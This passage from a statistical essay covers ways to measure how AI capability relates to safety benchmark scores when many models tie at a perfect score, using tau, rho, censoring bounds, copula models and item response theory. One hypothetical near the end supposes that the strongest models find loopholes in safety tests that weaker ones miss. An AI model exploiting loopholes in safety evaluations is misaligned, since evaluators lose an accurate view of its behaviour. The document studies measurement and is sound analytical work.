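A safety benchmark with a ceiling has the same form once each score is subtracted from the highest possible score. A refusal rate of 100% becomes a failure rate of zero, and 99.67% becomes 0.33%. This reflection reverses the order of the models but preserves every tie. To keep the sign of the correlation, a researcher has to reflect capability too, for instance by subtracting each capability score from a number above the highest one.

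Perrone, van den Heuvel and Zhan (2022), in *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data*, build on earlier work that splits tau into a part from the spike and a part from the rest. Their formula allows for spikes in both variables. If only safety has a ceiling, a share p of the models reach it, and there are no other ties, it reduces to

tau-a = (1 − p)² · T + 2p(1 − p) · D

Here T is tau among the models below the ceiling. D is the probability that a randomly chosen perfect scorer is more capable than a randomly chosen model below the ceiling, minus the probability that it is less capable. Pairs with both models at the ceiling make up the remaining share, p², and add nothing.

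Since neither T nor D can exceed 1, tau-a can't exceed (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p) = 1 − p². Michel Denuit and Mhamed Mesfioui published this bound in 2017. It depends only on the marginal distributions and is sharp, meaning some arrangement of the scores reaches it. The same reasoning covers spikes in both variables. Pairing the two variables' values in the same order, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, produces the strongest positive dependence the marginals allow, and pairing them in opposite orders produces the strongest negative dependence. The coefficients for these two arrangements are sharp bounds on the coefficient for the recorded scores, not on the hidden correlation.

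The earlier estimators assumed no ties away from the spike. Perrone and colleagues added terms for such ties, and a benchmark with a few hundred prompts would need those terms too. They tested the extended estimator on simulated samples of 150 observations and report that tau-b did so poorly that they left it out of their table. This is weak evidence against tau-b, because the true value in the simulations was the population version of tau-a, and tau-b estimates a different quantity.

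Rho is harder to split. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) corrected an error in an earlier formula for doing so. Rho can be defined using three models at a time, by comparing the capability of model 1 with that of model 2, and the safety of model 1 with that of model 3. The earlier formula took the comparisons in which all four reflected scores are above zero and treated their contribution as the rho of the data away from the spike. However, these comparisons don't use model 2's safety score, which may still be at the ceiling. If it is, model 2 is probably more capable than the models below the ceiling, which changes the result. The same applies to model 3's capability score if the capability test also has a ceiling.

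The corrected formula separates these cases and gives a new upper bound, since the published bound relied on the faulty formula. The maximum is 1 − p³ for the version of rho without a tie correction in the denominator, where p is the larger of the two spikes. If only safety has a spike, midrank rho has a maximum of √(1 − p³), which agrees with the formula derived above when n is large. The correction can be large. With 80% of the models at the ceiling on safety and no ties on capability, the maximum without the tie correction is 0.488, of which 0.48 comes from a term for comparisons between perfect scorers and the rest that was missing from the earlier formula.

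Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to counts in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* and show how to interpret an estimate relative to its bounds. In one simulation with strong dependence and heavy spikes in both variables, the average estimate was 0.35 and the upper bound was only 0.40, so they describe the association as strong.

Their example with real data gave a different result. Among 40,284 Spanish policyholders, 94% made no motor claim and 91% made no home claim over the period. Rho between the numbers of motor and home claims is 0.0031, with estimated bounds of −0.016 and 0.17. Dividing rho by its maximum gives only about 0.02, so a coefficient can stay small after rescaling even when its attainable range is narrow.

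The insurance bounds are also very unequal, because the negative limit is much closer to zero than the positive one when both variables have a large spike at the same end. A negative coefficient therefore has to be divided by the absolute value of the attainable minimum, which matters if the capability test is saturated too. If only safety has ties, the two limits are equal in size.

### What rescaling assumes

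Gamma does not reflect how many pairs it leaves out. In the ten-model example, it is 1 based on 17 of the 45 pairs, and it would still be 1 if only one of those 17 were usable. When 27 of 30 models are at the ceiling, 81 of the 84 untied pairs compare a model at the ceiling with one below it. Near saturation, gamma therefore shows little more than whether the models with perfect scores are more capable than the few that failed something.

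Rescaling also magnifies correlations that arise by chance. In Anthropic's election test, the single failed prompt gives a tau-b of −0.71 and a rho of −0.77. These are the lowest values possible when three of four models are tied, so rescaling turns both into −1.

Defenders of gamma can reply that strength and precision are separate, and that the number of usable pairs affects precision and can be reported next to the coefficient. Tau-b mixes the two, so a low value could reflect either a weak association or an easy test. Suppose thirty models take two safety benchmarks, and neither benchmark has any discordant pairs with capability. If the first has no ties and the second has 24 models at the ceiling, tau-b is 1 for the first and 0.60 for the second. A researcher looking for safety benchmarks that are separate from capability would choose the second only because it is easier.

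Educational testing offers a precedent for using gamma. *Goodman–Kruskal gamma and Dimension-Corrected Gamma in Educational Measurement Settings* recommends it for relating a single test question to the total score, partly because gamma can reach 1 however difficult the question is and however many pairs are tied. Nearly every student may get an easy question right, but that alone does not show that the question has little to do with ability. For questions with more than four score categories, the article finds that gamma underestimates the association.

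A more serious problem is that rescaling extrapolates from the untied models to the tied ones, at least if the aim is to learn about hidden scores. Suppose the S tied pairs had the same balance of concordance and discordance as the others. They would add gamma · S to the numerator, and tau over all pairs would be

(P − Q + gamma · S) / N = gamma

because P − Q = gamma · (N − S). Gamma is therefore the right answer for the hidden scores only if the tied pairs follow the pattern of the rest. If the hidden order of the tied models had nothing to do with capability, the right answer would on average be tau-a.

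Another set of ten models shows how this can go wrong. The five most capable have perfect safety scores. The other five, from least to most capable, have safety ranks of 3, 4, 1, 5 and 2. All 25 pairs with one model at the ceiling and one below it are concordant. Of the ten pairs with both models below the ceiling, five are concordant and five are discordant. Gamma is 25/35 = 0.71 and the rescaled rho is 0.85. But T is zero, so the benchmark shows no link among models of fairly similar capability. The five perfect scorers are also fairly similar in capability, so T is a better guide to their hidden order than gamma. Using T for the tied pairs gives an overall tau of 25/45 = 0.56, well below gamma.

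Anyone who reports gamma can run this check by computing T and D separately if enough models score below the ceiling. On heavily saturated benchmarks, too few usually do. Tied models also tend to be closer together in hidden score than models on opposite sides of the ceiling, so capability probably predicts their order less well, which would make gamma too high.

Defenders of gamma can present it as a result for the untied pairs alone, which requires no assumptions about the tied models or any hidden scores. This is a good defense as long as the researcher states the restriction. But if the strongest models all have perfect scores, a gamma of 1 is not evidence that safety rises with capability among them.

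## Treating a perfect score as a lower limit, and the bounds that follow

Anyone who uses gamma to describe hidden scores assumes that the tied models follow the same pattern as the others. A more cautious researcher can make no assumption about the order of the tied models and calculate how much that order could change the correlation.

When a medical survival study ends, some patients are still alive, and the researchers know only that each of them lived at least as long as the study followed them. Statisticians call such a survival time right-censored. A score at a benchmark's ceiling is also right-censored, because the hidden score could lie anywhere from the ceiling upwards. Nobody can order two models at the ceiling, but both have higher hidden scores than any model below it.

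A score is interval-censored if researchers know only that its exact value lies between two others. *Estimation of Conditional Kendall's Tau for Bivariate Interval Censored Data* (Kim, 2015) analyses the date of HIV infection, which falls between a patient's last negative test and first positive one. Rounding also makes a benchmark score interval-censored, since a printed 0.97 can stand for anything from 0.965 to 0.975.

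### Bounds from the tied pairs

As before, P of the N pairs are concordant and Q are discordant. Let U be the number of pairs tied on capability, on safety or on both. If the scores below the ceiling are exact, the untied pairs keep their order when the ceiling is removed. Each tied pair would turn out either concordant or discordant, assuming that no two hidden scores are exactly equal, and would add 1 or −1 to the numerator of tau. The hidden tau therefore lies between

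(P − Q − U) / N and (P − Q + U) / N

The midpoint is tau-a, and the width is 2U/N.

The rank correlation can reach either end of the range. It reaches the upper end when models tied on safety are ranked by capability and models tied on capability are ranked by safety. It reaches the lower end when these rankings are reversed. Models tied on both benchmarks go in the same order on each for the upper end and in opposite orders for the lower. These rules never conflict, so narrowing the range requires further information or assumptions.

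In the ten-model example, the hidden tau is between 0.56 and 1 when five models are tied at the top. When eight are tied, it is between (17 − 28)/45 = −0.24 and 1, so its sign is unknown. The same tie-breaks give the range of the hidden rho, which is 0.76 to 1 with five models tied and −0.02 to 1 with eight.

The next table gives the range of the hidden tau for thirty models with no ties except at the safety ceiling. In one column, every untied pair is concordant, and in the other, gamma is about 0.5.

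| Models at the ceiling (of 30) | Tied pairs (of 435) | Hidden tau if gamma is 1 | Hidden tau if gamma is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.47 to 0.51 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.34 to 0.55 |
| 15 | 105 | 0.52 to 1 | 0.14 to 0.62 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.13 to 1 | −0.16 to 0.72 |
| 24 | 276 | −0.27 to 1 | −0.45 to 0.82 |
| 27 | 351 | −0.61 to 1 | −0.71 to 0.90 |

The sign is certain only if |P − Q| is larger than U. When gamma is 1, this requires fewer than half of the pairs to be tied. The share of tied pairs is roughly the square of the share of models at the ceiling, so the sign becomes uncertain once about 71% of the models reach the ceiling. When gamma is 0.5, the limit is a third of the pairs, or about 58% of the models.

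### Scores with an error range

So far, we have assumed that a perfect score proves the hidden score is at or above the ceiling, and that a score just below the ceiling is exact. Neither assumption is safe on a test of a few hundred prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time still passes 300 prompts in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so a perfect score on such a test is at most decent evidence of a long-run pass rate above 99%. One solution is to give each model a range of scores and treat a pair as ordered only if their ranges don't overlap.

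In Anthropic's election test, three pairs are discordant and three are tied, so the hidden tau lies between −1 and 0 if the scores are exact. But the range of the one imperfect score overlaps the ranges of the other three. If we allow for those ranges, no pair is ordered, and the hidden tau could be anything from −1 to 1.

Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, publishes ranges of ranks in place of tied ranks. Each model has a raw rank, which is unique, and a "rank spread" based on the confidence intervals of all the models' scores:

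best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

In the ten-model example, such ranks would give each of the eight models with perfect safety scores a range of 1 to 8, counting from the top. The midrank method gives all eight a rank of 4.5.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule finds too many ties for a rank correlation. Suppose model A's score lies between 90 and 94, B's between 92 and 98, and C's between 96 and 99. C is certainly better than A, but B could be better or worse than either. C's rank spread is therefore 1 to 2, and A's is 2 to 3. The spreads overlap at rank 2, so Arena's rule counts A and C as tied. Comparing the score ranges directly avoids this mistake.

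The same three models show that the formula's lower bound can be too low when ranges overlap in a chain. Suppose capability rises from A to B to C. A and C are concordant and the other two pairs are unordered, so the formula gives bounds of −0.33 and 1. A tau of −0.33 would require C to be worse than B and B worse than A, which is impossible because C is better than A. The three orders that the ranges allow give taus of 1, 0.33 and 0.33, so the true lower bound is 0.33.

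A confidence interval can also fail to contain the true score. With thirty models and independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one fails is 79%. Bounds meant to hold for all the models at once therefore need wider intervals.

### Methods for censored survival times

Medical statisticians usually want a single estimate. Beaudoin (2007), in *Estimation de la dépendance et choix de modèles pour des données bivariées*, reviews the main ways to get one. The simplest, which David Oakes proposed in 1982, scores every pair whose order is uncertain as 0 and divides by the total number of pairs. It works as a test of independence, but if the variables are related, the estimate is biased however large the sample. In 2006 Oakes proposed dividing by the number of pairs whose order is certain instead. Brown, Hollander and Korwar's 1974 method scores each uncertain pair by the estimated probability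 of each order and uses the denominator of tau-b. Lim's 2006 method averages tau over all the orders that the data allow, or over a random sample of them.

These methods were designed for patients whose follow-up times vary. If every model has the same ceiling and there are no other ties, they give the usual rank correlation coefficients.

| Method | Treatment of uncertain pairs | Result with one shared ceiling |
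|---|---|---|
| Oakes, 1982 | score of 0, all pairs in the denominator | tau-a |
| Lim, 2006 | average over all possible orders | tau-a |
| Brown, Hollander and Korwar, 1974 | estimated probability of each order | tau-b |
| Oakes, 2006 | left out | gamma |

The entry for Lim follows from the earlier result that random tie-breaking gives tau-a on average. Brown, Hollander and Korwar's method leads to tau-b because two models at the same ceiling are equally likely to be in either order, so the pair scores 0.

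A more refined method, from *IPCW Estimator for Kendall's Tau under Bivariate Censoring* (Lakhal, Rivest and Beaudoin, 2009), weights the orderable pairs. A pair is orderable if we can tell from the data whether it is concordant or discordant. When only survival time is censored, this means the researchers could have followed both patients for longer than the shorter of the two survival times. Pairs that include an early death are therefore overrepresented among orderable pairs. To correct this, the method divides each orderable pair's contribution by its chance of being orderable. If half of all patients could be followed for more than five years, a pair whose shorter survival time is five years has a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of being orderable, so it counts four times.

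Weighting works well when follow-up varies. In the simulations in Beaudoin's thesis, with 400 observations and up to 40% of one variable censored, the average error was below 0.002, compared with up to 0.028 for the method of Brown and colleagues. But weighting has no effect when all models share the same ceiling. A pair with at least one model below the ceiling can always be ordered and gets a weight of 1, while a pair with both models at the ceiling can never be ordered, and no weight can recover its order. The result is tau-a or gamma, depending on the denominator.

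*Estimating global and local measures of association for bivariate interval censored data*, by Bogaerts and Lesaffre, describes and tests a method that Betensky and Finkelstein proposed in 1999 for interval-censored data. The method estimates the joint distribution of the two variables, uses it to fill in the missing values several times, and scores the pairs that remain uncertain as 0. Kim's method counts only the pairs whose ranges don't overlap on either variable. Both methods do well under moderate censoring and badly when many of the highest values are missing. In Bogaerts and Lesaffre's simulations with a true tau of 0.63 and 75% of the values right-censored, Betensky and Finkelstein's estimate was typically 0.17 too low, and the common shortcut of replacing each range with its midpoint was 0.45 too low. Kim's estimate was also too low under heavy right-censoring, but by less, at about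 0.66 for a true tau of 0.7.

### Independent censoring and the shared ceiling

These methods assume independent censoring, meaning the limit on what researchers can observe is unrelated to the hidden value. Dabrowska (1986) makes the same assumption in *Rank Tests for Independence for Bivariate Censored Data*, which extends Spearman's correlation to censored data. The assumption would fail in a medical study if the sickest patients tended to drop out early.

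A benchmark ceiling satisfies this assumption if it is the same for every model, because a shared limit can't depend on how good a model is. The best models are the most likely to reach the ceiling, but that doesn't violate the assumption, just as it isn't violated in a survival study when the patients who live longest are the most likely to outlast the study. The assumption is more doubtful when ceilings differ, for example if developers give a harder version of a test only to their strongest models.

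A shared ceiling does break the condition that every pair must have some chance of being orderable. When patients join a study at different times, the researchers follow some of them long enough to compare even the longest survivors. If all models have the same ceiling, none gets the equivalent of a longer follow-up. Beaudoin splits the hidden tau into two averages, one over the pairs that could be ordered and one over the pairs that could not, each weighted by its share of the pairs. The data contain no information about the second average, and Beaudoin concludes that this information "is not recoverable".

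In *Kendall's Tau for Two-Sample Inference Problems*, Tai, Wang and Wells (2022) need the same condition to compare two groups of patients. When follow-up is too short, they either restrict the claim to the pairs that could be ordered or assume a mathematical form for the unseen survival times. Among 119 dialysis patients, 78% of whom had censored infection times, four such forms gave values of tau from −0.48 to −0.65. They recommend this approach as a sensitivity analysis, to check how much the answer depends on the assumption.

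### Allowing for a third variable

Newer models are usually more capable, and they may also have had better safety training. Capability and safety could then be correlated simply because both improve with release date. Kendall's partial tau is meant to remove the influence of such a third variable. If 1 stands for safety, 2 for capability and 3 for release date, it is

tau₁₂.₃ = (tau₁₂ − tau₁₃ · tau₂₃) / √( (1 − tau₁₃²)(1 − tau₂₃²) )

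*A test for partial correlation with censored astronomical data* (Akritas and Siebert, 1995) extended this coefficient to censored data and added a significance test. Astronomical data are often left-censored, because when a source is too faint to detect, astronomers know only an upper limit on its brightness. The benchmark equivalent is a test so hard that several models score zero. Akritas and Siebert multiply every value by −1, which turns left-censoring into right-censoring, and then compute each tau by Oakes's 1982 rule.

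They applied the method to galaxies that emit strong radio waves. A distant galaxy has to be very luminous to enter such a sample, so radio and X-ray luminosity both tend to rise with distance, even if they have no other connection. Among 68 galaxies, 28 of which had only an upper limit for X-rays, tau between total radio and X-ray luminosity was 0.26. After allowing for distance, it fell to 0.12 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Tau between X-rays and the radio emission of the galaxy's core fell less, from 0.31 to 0.25.

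When safety scores have a ceiling, Oakes's rule shrinks the correlations of safety with capability (tau₁₂) and with release date (tau₁₃). It doesn't shrink the correlation between capability and release date (tau₂₃), because neither has a ceiling. If tau₁₂ and tau₁₃ shrink in the same proportion, so does the numerator of the partial tau, and a partial tau of zero stays zero. The method is therefore better for testing whether the partial tau is zero than for estimating its size. For example, suppose the hidden values are 0.7 for tau₁₂, 0.5 for tau₁₃ and 0.6 for tau₂₃, which makes the partial tau 0.58. If ties halve tau₁₂ and tau₁₃, the partial tau falls to 0.26.

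In simulations with no real link between the two variables being tested, Akritas and Siebert's test wrongly found one in 7.1% of samples of 30 and 4.9% of samples of 80, against a target of 5%. These results are reassuring about small samples, but the third variable was unrelated to the other two in every simulation. They don't show how the test performs when the third variable drives both of the others, as release date does.

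### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Wang and Wells (2000), in *Estimation of Kendall's Tau under Censoring*, proposed bounds for survival data and admitted that these "can be very wide and contain very little information". The bounds were narrow when follow-up varied, averaging only about 0.02 apart in simulations with 200 observations and about 30% of the values censored on each variable. If 30% of models share a ceiling on safety, counting the pairs tied there gives a width of about 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, even with no censoring on capability. That is much wider, but still narrow enough to separate a strong correlation from a weak one. The bounds are less informative when most of the models are at the ceiling.

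Critics can also object that the extremes are implausible. The lower bound of −0.24 for eight tied models requires their hidden safety order to be the exact reverse of their capability order. If all 40,320 possible orders were equally likely, the overall tau would have a 1.6% chance of being negative and a 97% chance of falling between 0.02 and 0.73. But that calculation assumes that capability is unrelated to safety among the strongest models, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

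A more useful response is to add assumptions one at a time and show what each contributes. If the hidden tau among the tied pairs is t, the overall tau is

(P − Q + t · U) / N

Assuming only that t isn't negative raises the lower bound to tau-a, which makes the range 0.38 to 1 with eight of ten models tied. In the formula, the overall correlation is zero when t = −(P − Q)/U. If all the untied pairs are concordant, this value is −17/28 = −0.61 with eight of ten tied, so only a strong reversal among the top models would cancel the correlation in the other pairs. With 27 of 30 tied, it is −84/351 = −0.24, so a fairly mild reversal would be enough.

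## Estimating the hidden correlation with a statistical model

The bounds on the hidden tau are wide because we don't know the hidden order of the tied models, summarised by t. A statistical model can supply a value for t by describing how hidden scores turn into recorded ones, which lets us work backwards from the recorded scores to the hidden correlation. This gives one number instead of a range, but its accuracy depends on how well the statistical model describes that process.

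### The latent Gaussian copula

The most developed model of this kind is the latent Gaussian copula. A copula describes how two variables depend on each other, separately from how each is distributed. "Latent" means hidden, and "Gaussian" means that the dependence has the same form as between two normally distributed variables. Biostatisticians use the method for data sets that mix different kinds of measurement, such as gene activity, the presence or absence of mutations, and counts with many zeros. Yoon, Carroll and Gaynanova (2018), in *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types*, extended the method to variables with many zeros, and this extension also suits benchmarks where many models tie at the maximum score.

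In the model, each AI system has two hidden normal values, one for capability and one for safety, whose Pearson correlation across systems is r. An increasing function turns each normal value into a hidden score. This function can stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, and its form can remain unknown. The benchmark records hidden safety scores up to the ceiling unchanged and records any higher score as the ceiling score.

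Increasing functions don't change the order of any pair, so the expected tau-a depends only on r and on where the ceiling cuts the hidden normal values. We can estimate this cutoff from the share of models at the ceiling. If half the models have perfect scores, the estimated cutoff is 0, the middle of the normal curve. If 80% do, it is −0.84, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

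A bridge function gives the expected tau-a for each value of the hidden correlation r. A researcher computes tau-a from the recorded scores and finds the r that would produce it. Ties shrink tau-a, but the bridge function accounts for this. Quan, Booth and Wells (2018), in *Rank-based approach for estimating correlations in mixed ordinal data*, explain that tau-b would be harder to use because it is a ratio of random quantities, which makes its exact bridge function intractable.

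The estimate of r is a Pearson correlation between the hidden normal values, so one more step is needed to get a rank correlation:

hidden tau = (2/π) · arcsin(r)

hidden rho = (6/π) · arcsin(r/2)

An r of 0.6, for example, corresponds to a hidden tau of 0.41 and a hidden rho of 0.58.

### Bridge functions for three kinds of score

The functions below apply when no capability scores are tied. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Φ₂ and Φ₃ are the corresponding joint probabilities for two and three such variables, whose correlations are listed after the semicolon.

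| Safety scores | Expected tau-a | Cutoff Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, no ties | (2/π) · arcsin(r) | none |
| Binary (pass or fail) | 4Φ₂(Δ, 0; r/√2) − 2Φ(Δ) | Φ⁻¹(share that fail) |
| Truncated (one large tied group at the end of the scale) | 4Φ₃(−Δ, 0, 0; R) − 2Φ₂(−Δ, 0; 1/√2) | Φ⁻¹(share in the tied group) |

In the last row, R stands for three correlations: 1/√2 between the first and second variables, r/√2 between the first and third, and r between the second and third.

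Yoon and colleagues derived the truncated function for data with a spike at zero. To use it for a ceiling, we reflect the scores on both benchmarks, as with the insurance data. The normal curve is symmetric, so the formula stays the same, with Δ = Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of models at the ceiling.

In the truncated function, 2Φ₂(−Δ, 0; 1/√2) equals 1 − p², the probability that a random pair of models is untied on safety, and 2Φ₃ is the probability that the pair is concordant. Tau-a is the concordant share minus the discordant share. It therefore equals twice the concordant share minus the untied share, which gives the formula in the table. When r is 1, every untied pair is concordant and tau-a equals 1 − p², the upper bound that Denuit and Mesfioui published.

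If exactly half the models are at the ceiling, Δ is 0 and the function reduces to

tau-a = ( arcsin(r/√2) + arcsin(r) ) / π

All these functions are strictly increasing in r, so no two values of r give the same expected tau-a. The binary and truncated functions generally have no simple inverse, so software searches for r numerically. Yoon, Müller and Gaynanova (2020) speed up the search in *Fast computation of latent correlations* by storing values on a grid and interpolating between them.

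A test with a few hundred prompts can also produce ties below the ceiling. Quan and colleagues handle these ties by treating the recorded scores as ordered categories separated by cutoffs. *Regression and Dimension Reduction for Multivariate Mixed-Type Data via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2022) extends the approach to the remaining combinations of score types, so capability scores can be tied or truncated too.

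### A pass-or-fail test by hand

The binary function can be inverted by hand when half the models pass. The cutoff Δ is then 0, and for two standard normal variables with correlation c,

Φ₂(0, 0; c) = 1/4 + arcsin(c) / (2π)

The bridge function uses c = r/√2 because it relates one model's hidden safety value to the difference in capability between two models. That difference has twice the variance of a single capability value, which divides the correlation by √2. Substituting gives

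tau-a = 4 · (1/4 + arcsin(r/√2) / (2π)) − 2 · (1/2) = (2/π) · arcsin(r/√2)

and therefore

r = √2 · sin(π · tau-a / 2)

If tau-a is 0.279, then π × 0.279 / 2 = 0.438. The sine of 0.438 is 0.424, and multiplying that by √2 gives r = 0.60.

A given tau-a implies a stronger hidden correlation when the benchmark records less about the order of the models. If there were no ties, a tau-a of 0.279 would imply an r of 0.42 and a hidden tau of 0.28. If half the models were tied at the ceiling and the benchmark fully ranked the rest, r would be 0.50 and the hidden tau would be 0.33. For a pass-or-fail benchmark, the hidden tau is 0.41.

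The idea is much older than the copula method. In 1900 Karl Pearson estimated the correlation between two hidden normal variables from a table of yes-or-no outcomes. The polychoric correlation extends this to several ordered categories, and the polyserial correlation covers one ordered and one continuous variable. Both assume that the hidden variables are normal, whereas the copula method assumes only that they become normal after an unknown increasing transformation. Dey and Zipunnikov point out that this flexibility makes no difference if all the observed variables are categorical, because categories contain too little information to identify the transformation. It helps when at least one variable is continuous or truncated.

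### Models of individual questions

The copula method starts from total scores. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, starts from the answers to individual questions. In a common version, the probability that a model passes a question is

σ( a(θ − d) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On a safety test, passing could mean refusing a harmful request.

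This method can break some ties. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5 both refused 96 of 112 malicious computer tasks. If they failed different tasks, and some tasks discriminate better than others, their estimated abilities would differ. But two models that pass every question have identical records, so the method gives them the same ability. On that test alone, the best-fitting ability for both is infinite, so ranking them requires results from other tests.

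Still, a question-level model describes a perfect score better than a sharp cutoff does, because it accounts for luck. Under this model, a perfect score makes a high failure rate unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

### Linking benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar curve to whole benchmarks. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used summary of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

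score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using only models with results on at least four. Models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as the sets of tests overlap enough to put everything on one scale.

WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, shows how this helps with saturation. Ho and colleagues expect that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both do extremely well on it. Their estimated capabilities are 2.28 and 2.51, on a scale where WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the curve predicts scores of 90.7% and 92.5%. Harder benchmarks separate the two models more clearly, and the index ranks o3 above o1.

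Few capability summaries have many ties, partly for this reason. Safety scores are harder to treat this way. If a researcher added a saturated safety benchmark to the capability tests and fitted a single number per model, the capability tests would determine the order of the tied models. Hidden safety would then be a function of capability, and the hidden correlation would be 1 by assumption, or −1 if the fitted slope were negative. A fair estimate needs a separate safety scale built from several safety benchmarks, including harder ones.

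A single number can't fully describe even capability alone. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability number with four abilities. The same kind of model could treat capability and safety as separate abilities and estimate the correlation between them.

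The ceiling is still a problem in these statistical models. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can keep even excellent AI models below 100%, but the curve they use approaches 100% as capability increases. A perfect score is also a problem, because the curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability.

Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) announced the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI sets scores above 0.999 to 0.999 before fitting. The model therefore treats a perfect score as exactly 99.9%, whereas a model with censoring would treat it as at least 99.9%.

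The choice of limit can affect a model's estimated capability. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 index points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% corresponds to 44 points above it. The 11-point difference is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which the index fixes at 20 points. A model's other scores reduce the effect, and Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Even so, Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the limit affects the index.

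### Precision among the strongest models

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), first posted in August 2026, measures how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The median standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth of the models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth. Zhu had expected saturation to make the estimates least precise for the strongest models.

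The reason is that companies and leaderboards test the strongest models on more benchmarks. Zhu found that capability level alone explained only 12.6% of the variation in standard errors, but adding the number of scores each model had raised this to 69.0%. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* likewise says that Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models and that its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier".

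So a saturated benchmark does little damage if the same models are also tested on enough unsaturated ones. This is encouraging for the capability scores in a capabilities correlation, but it doesn't apply to a single safety benchmark at its ceiling, because no other scores make up for the lost information.

Standard errors also assume that the fitted model is correct. When Zhu removed six benchmarks suspected of having leaked into training data, the order of the models barely changed (the rank correlation between the old and new estimates was 0.998), but the spacing between them changed a lot. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of price dropped from 0.89 to 0.38. A rank correlation uses only the order, so this problem hardly affects it.

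Zhu fitted item response models separately to five benchmarks with published question-level results. The resulting rankings had a median correlation of only 0.73 with the general scale, and the correlation for chess puzzles was 0.10. An AI model's place on a general scale can therefore be a poor guide to its place on a particular test, which a researcher needs to know to break a tie.

### Does the normal shape hold?

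The latent Gaussian copula extends the pattern among lower-scoring models to the tied ones. When half the models are at the ceiling, the copula implies the same tau among them as among the rest, because the normal distribution is symmetric. With a tau-a of 0.279, tau is 0.20 within each half and the hidden tau across all models is 0.33, compared with a gamma of 0.37. The copula is a more sensible way to extrapolate because, unlike gamma, it accounts for tied models being more alike.

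The extrapolation can still be wrong. In the earlier example of ten models, the top five have perfect scores and all 25 comparisons between them and the rest are concordant, but capability and safety are unrelated among the bottom five. Tau-a is 25/45 = 0.56. With half the models at the ceiling, the bridge function gives an r of 0.88 and a hidden tau of 0.68. An r of 0.88 also implies a tau of 0.51 among the models below the ceiling, where the actual value is 0. With only ten pairs below the ceiling, the mismatch could be chance. In a larger set, the same mismatch would show that the normal shape doesn't fit.

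This check can detect a bad fit below the ceiling but not above it. Suppose safety rises with capability up to some level and then falls, perhaps because the strongest models find loopholes that weaker ones miss. If the fall happens entirely above the ceiling, the recorded scores and the estimate of r are the same as if safety had kept rising. The bounds computed without a statistical model would still include the true value.

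### Censored and genuine ceiling scores

All these methods assume that models with perfect scores would differ if the scale went further, but sometimes they wouldn't. For example, a developer may have a policy of blocking every request on a certain topic with a filter placed in front of the model. Two models behind such filters would also get perfect scores on a harder set of prompts about that topic, so there is no hidden order to recover.

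Biologists have a similar problem, since a count of zero for a bacterium may mean that it was too rare to detect or that it wasn't there. Yoon and colleagues considered it reasonable to treat the zeros in their examples as values below a detection limit. For safety benchmarks, the assumption that tied models have a hidden order has to be defended case by case, because it changes the answer. In the pass-or-fail example, the hidden tau is 0.41 if there is a hidden order among the passing models and among the failing models. If the models in each group are truly equal, tau-a is correct at 0.279.

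If half the models score 100% and the rest score between 60% and 80%, the gap may suggest that the perfect scorers do something different in kind from the others. The copula method can't detect this, because its unknown increasing function can reproduce any gap. Better evidence comes from the developer's description of its safeguards, or from the responses, since a filter often returns the same message each time.

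Where both kinds of ceiling score are likely, a hurdle model is a better choice. Dey and Zipunnikov describe it as an extension of the Tobit model, which treats a pile-up at a limit as censoring of a hidden normal variable. The hurdle model treats scores at the limit and the remaining scores separately. Applied to a benchmark, it would estimate how capability affects an AI model's chance of reaching the ceiling, and how it affects the scores of those that don't. D and T, the two parts of tau-a for data with a spike, make the same division using ranks, and neither approach orders the perfect scorers.

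### Estimates from twenty models

The theory behind bridge functions concerns large samples. Yoon and colleagues prove that the error in r shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as long as r is not too close to 1 or −1 and the cutoff is not too extreme. Dey and Zipunnikov's main application has 9,478 people, while a capabilities correlation may be computed from only twenty models.

Suppose ten of twenty models pass a safety test. If capability and safety were unrelated, P − Q would have a variance of 10 × 10 × 21 / 3 = 700, so the standard error of tau-a would be √700 / 190 = 0.14. A tau-a of 0.279 is only two standard errors from zero, even though it converts into a large r of 0.60. The conversion increases both the estimate and its standard error, so it adds no evidence that a correlation exists.

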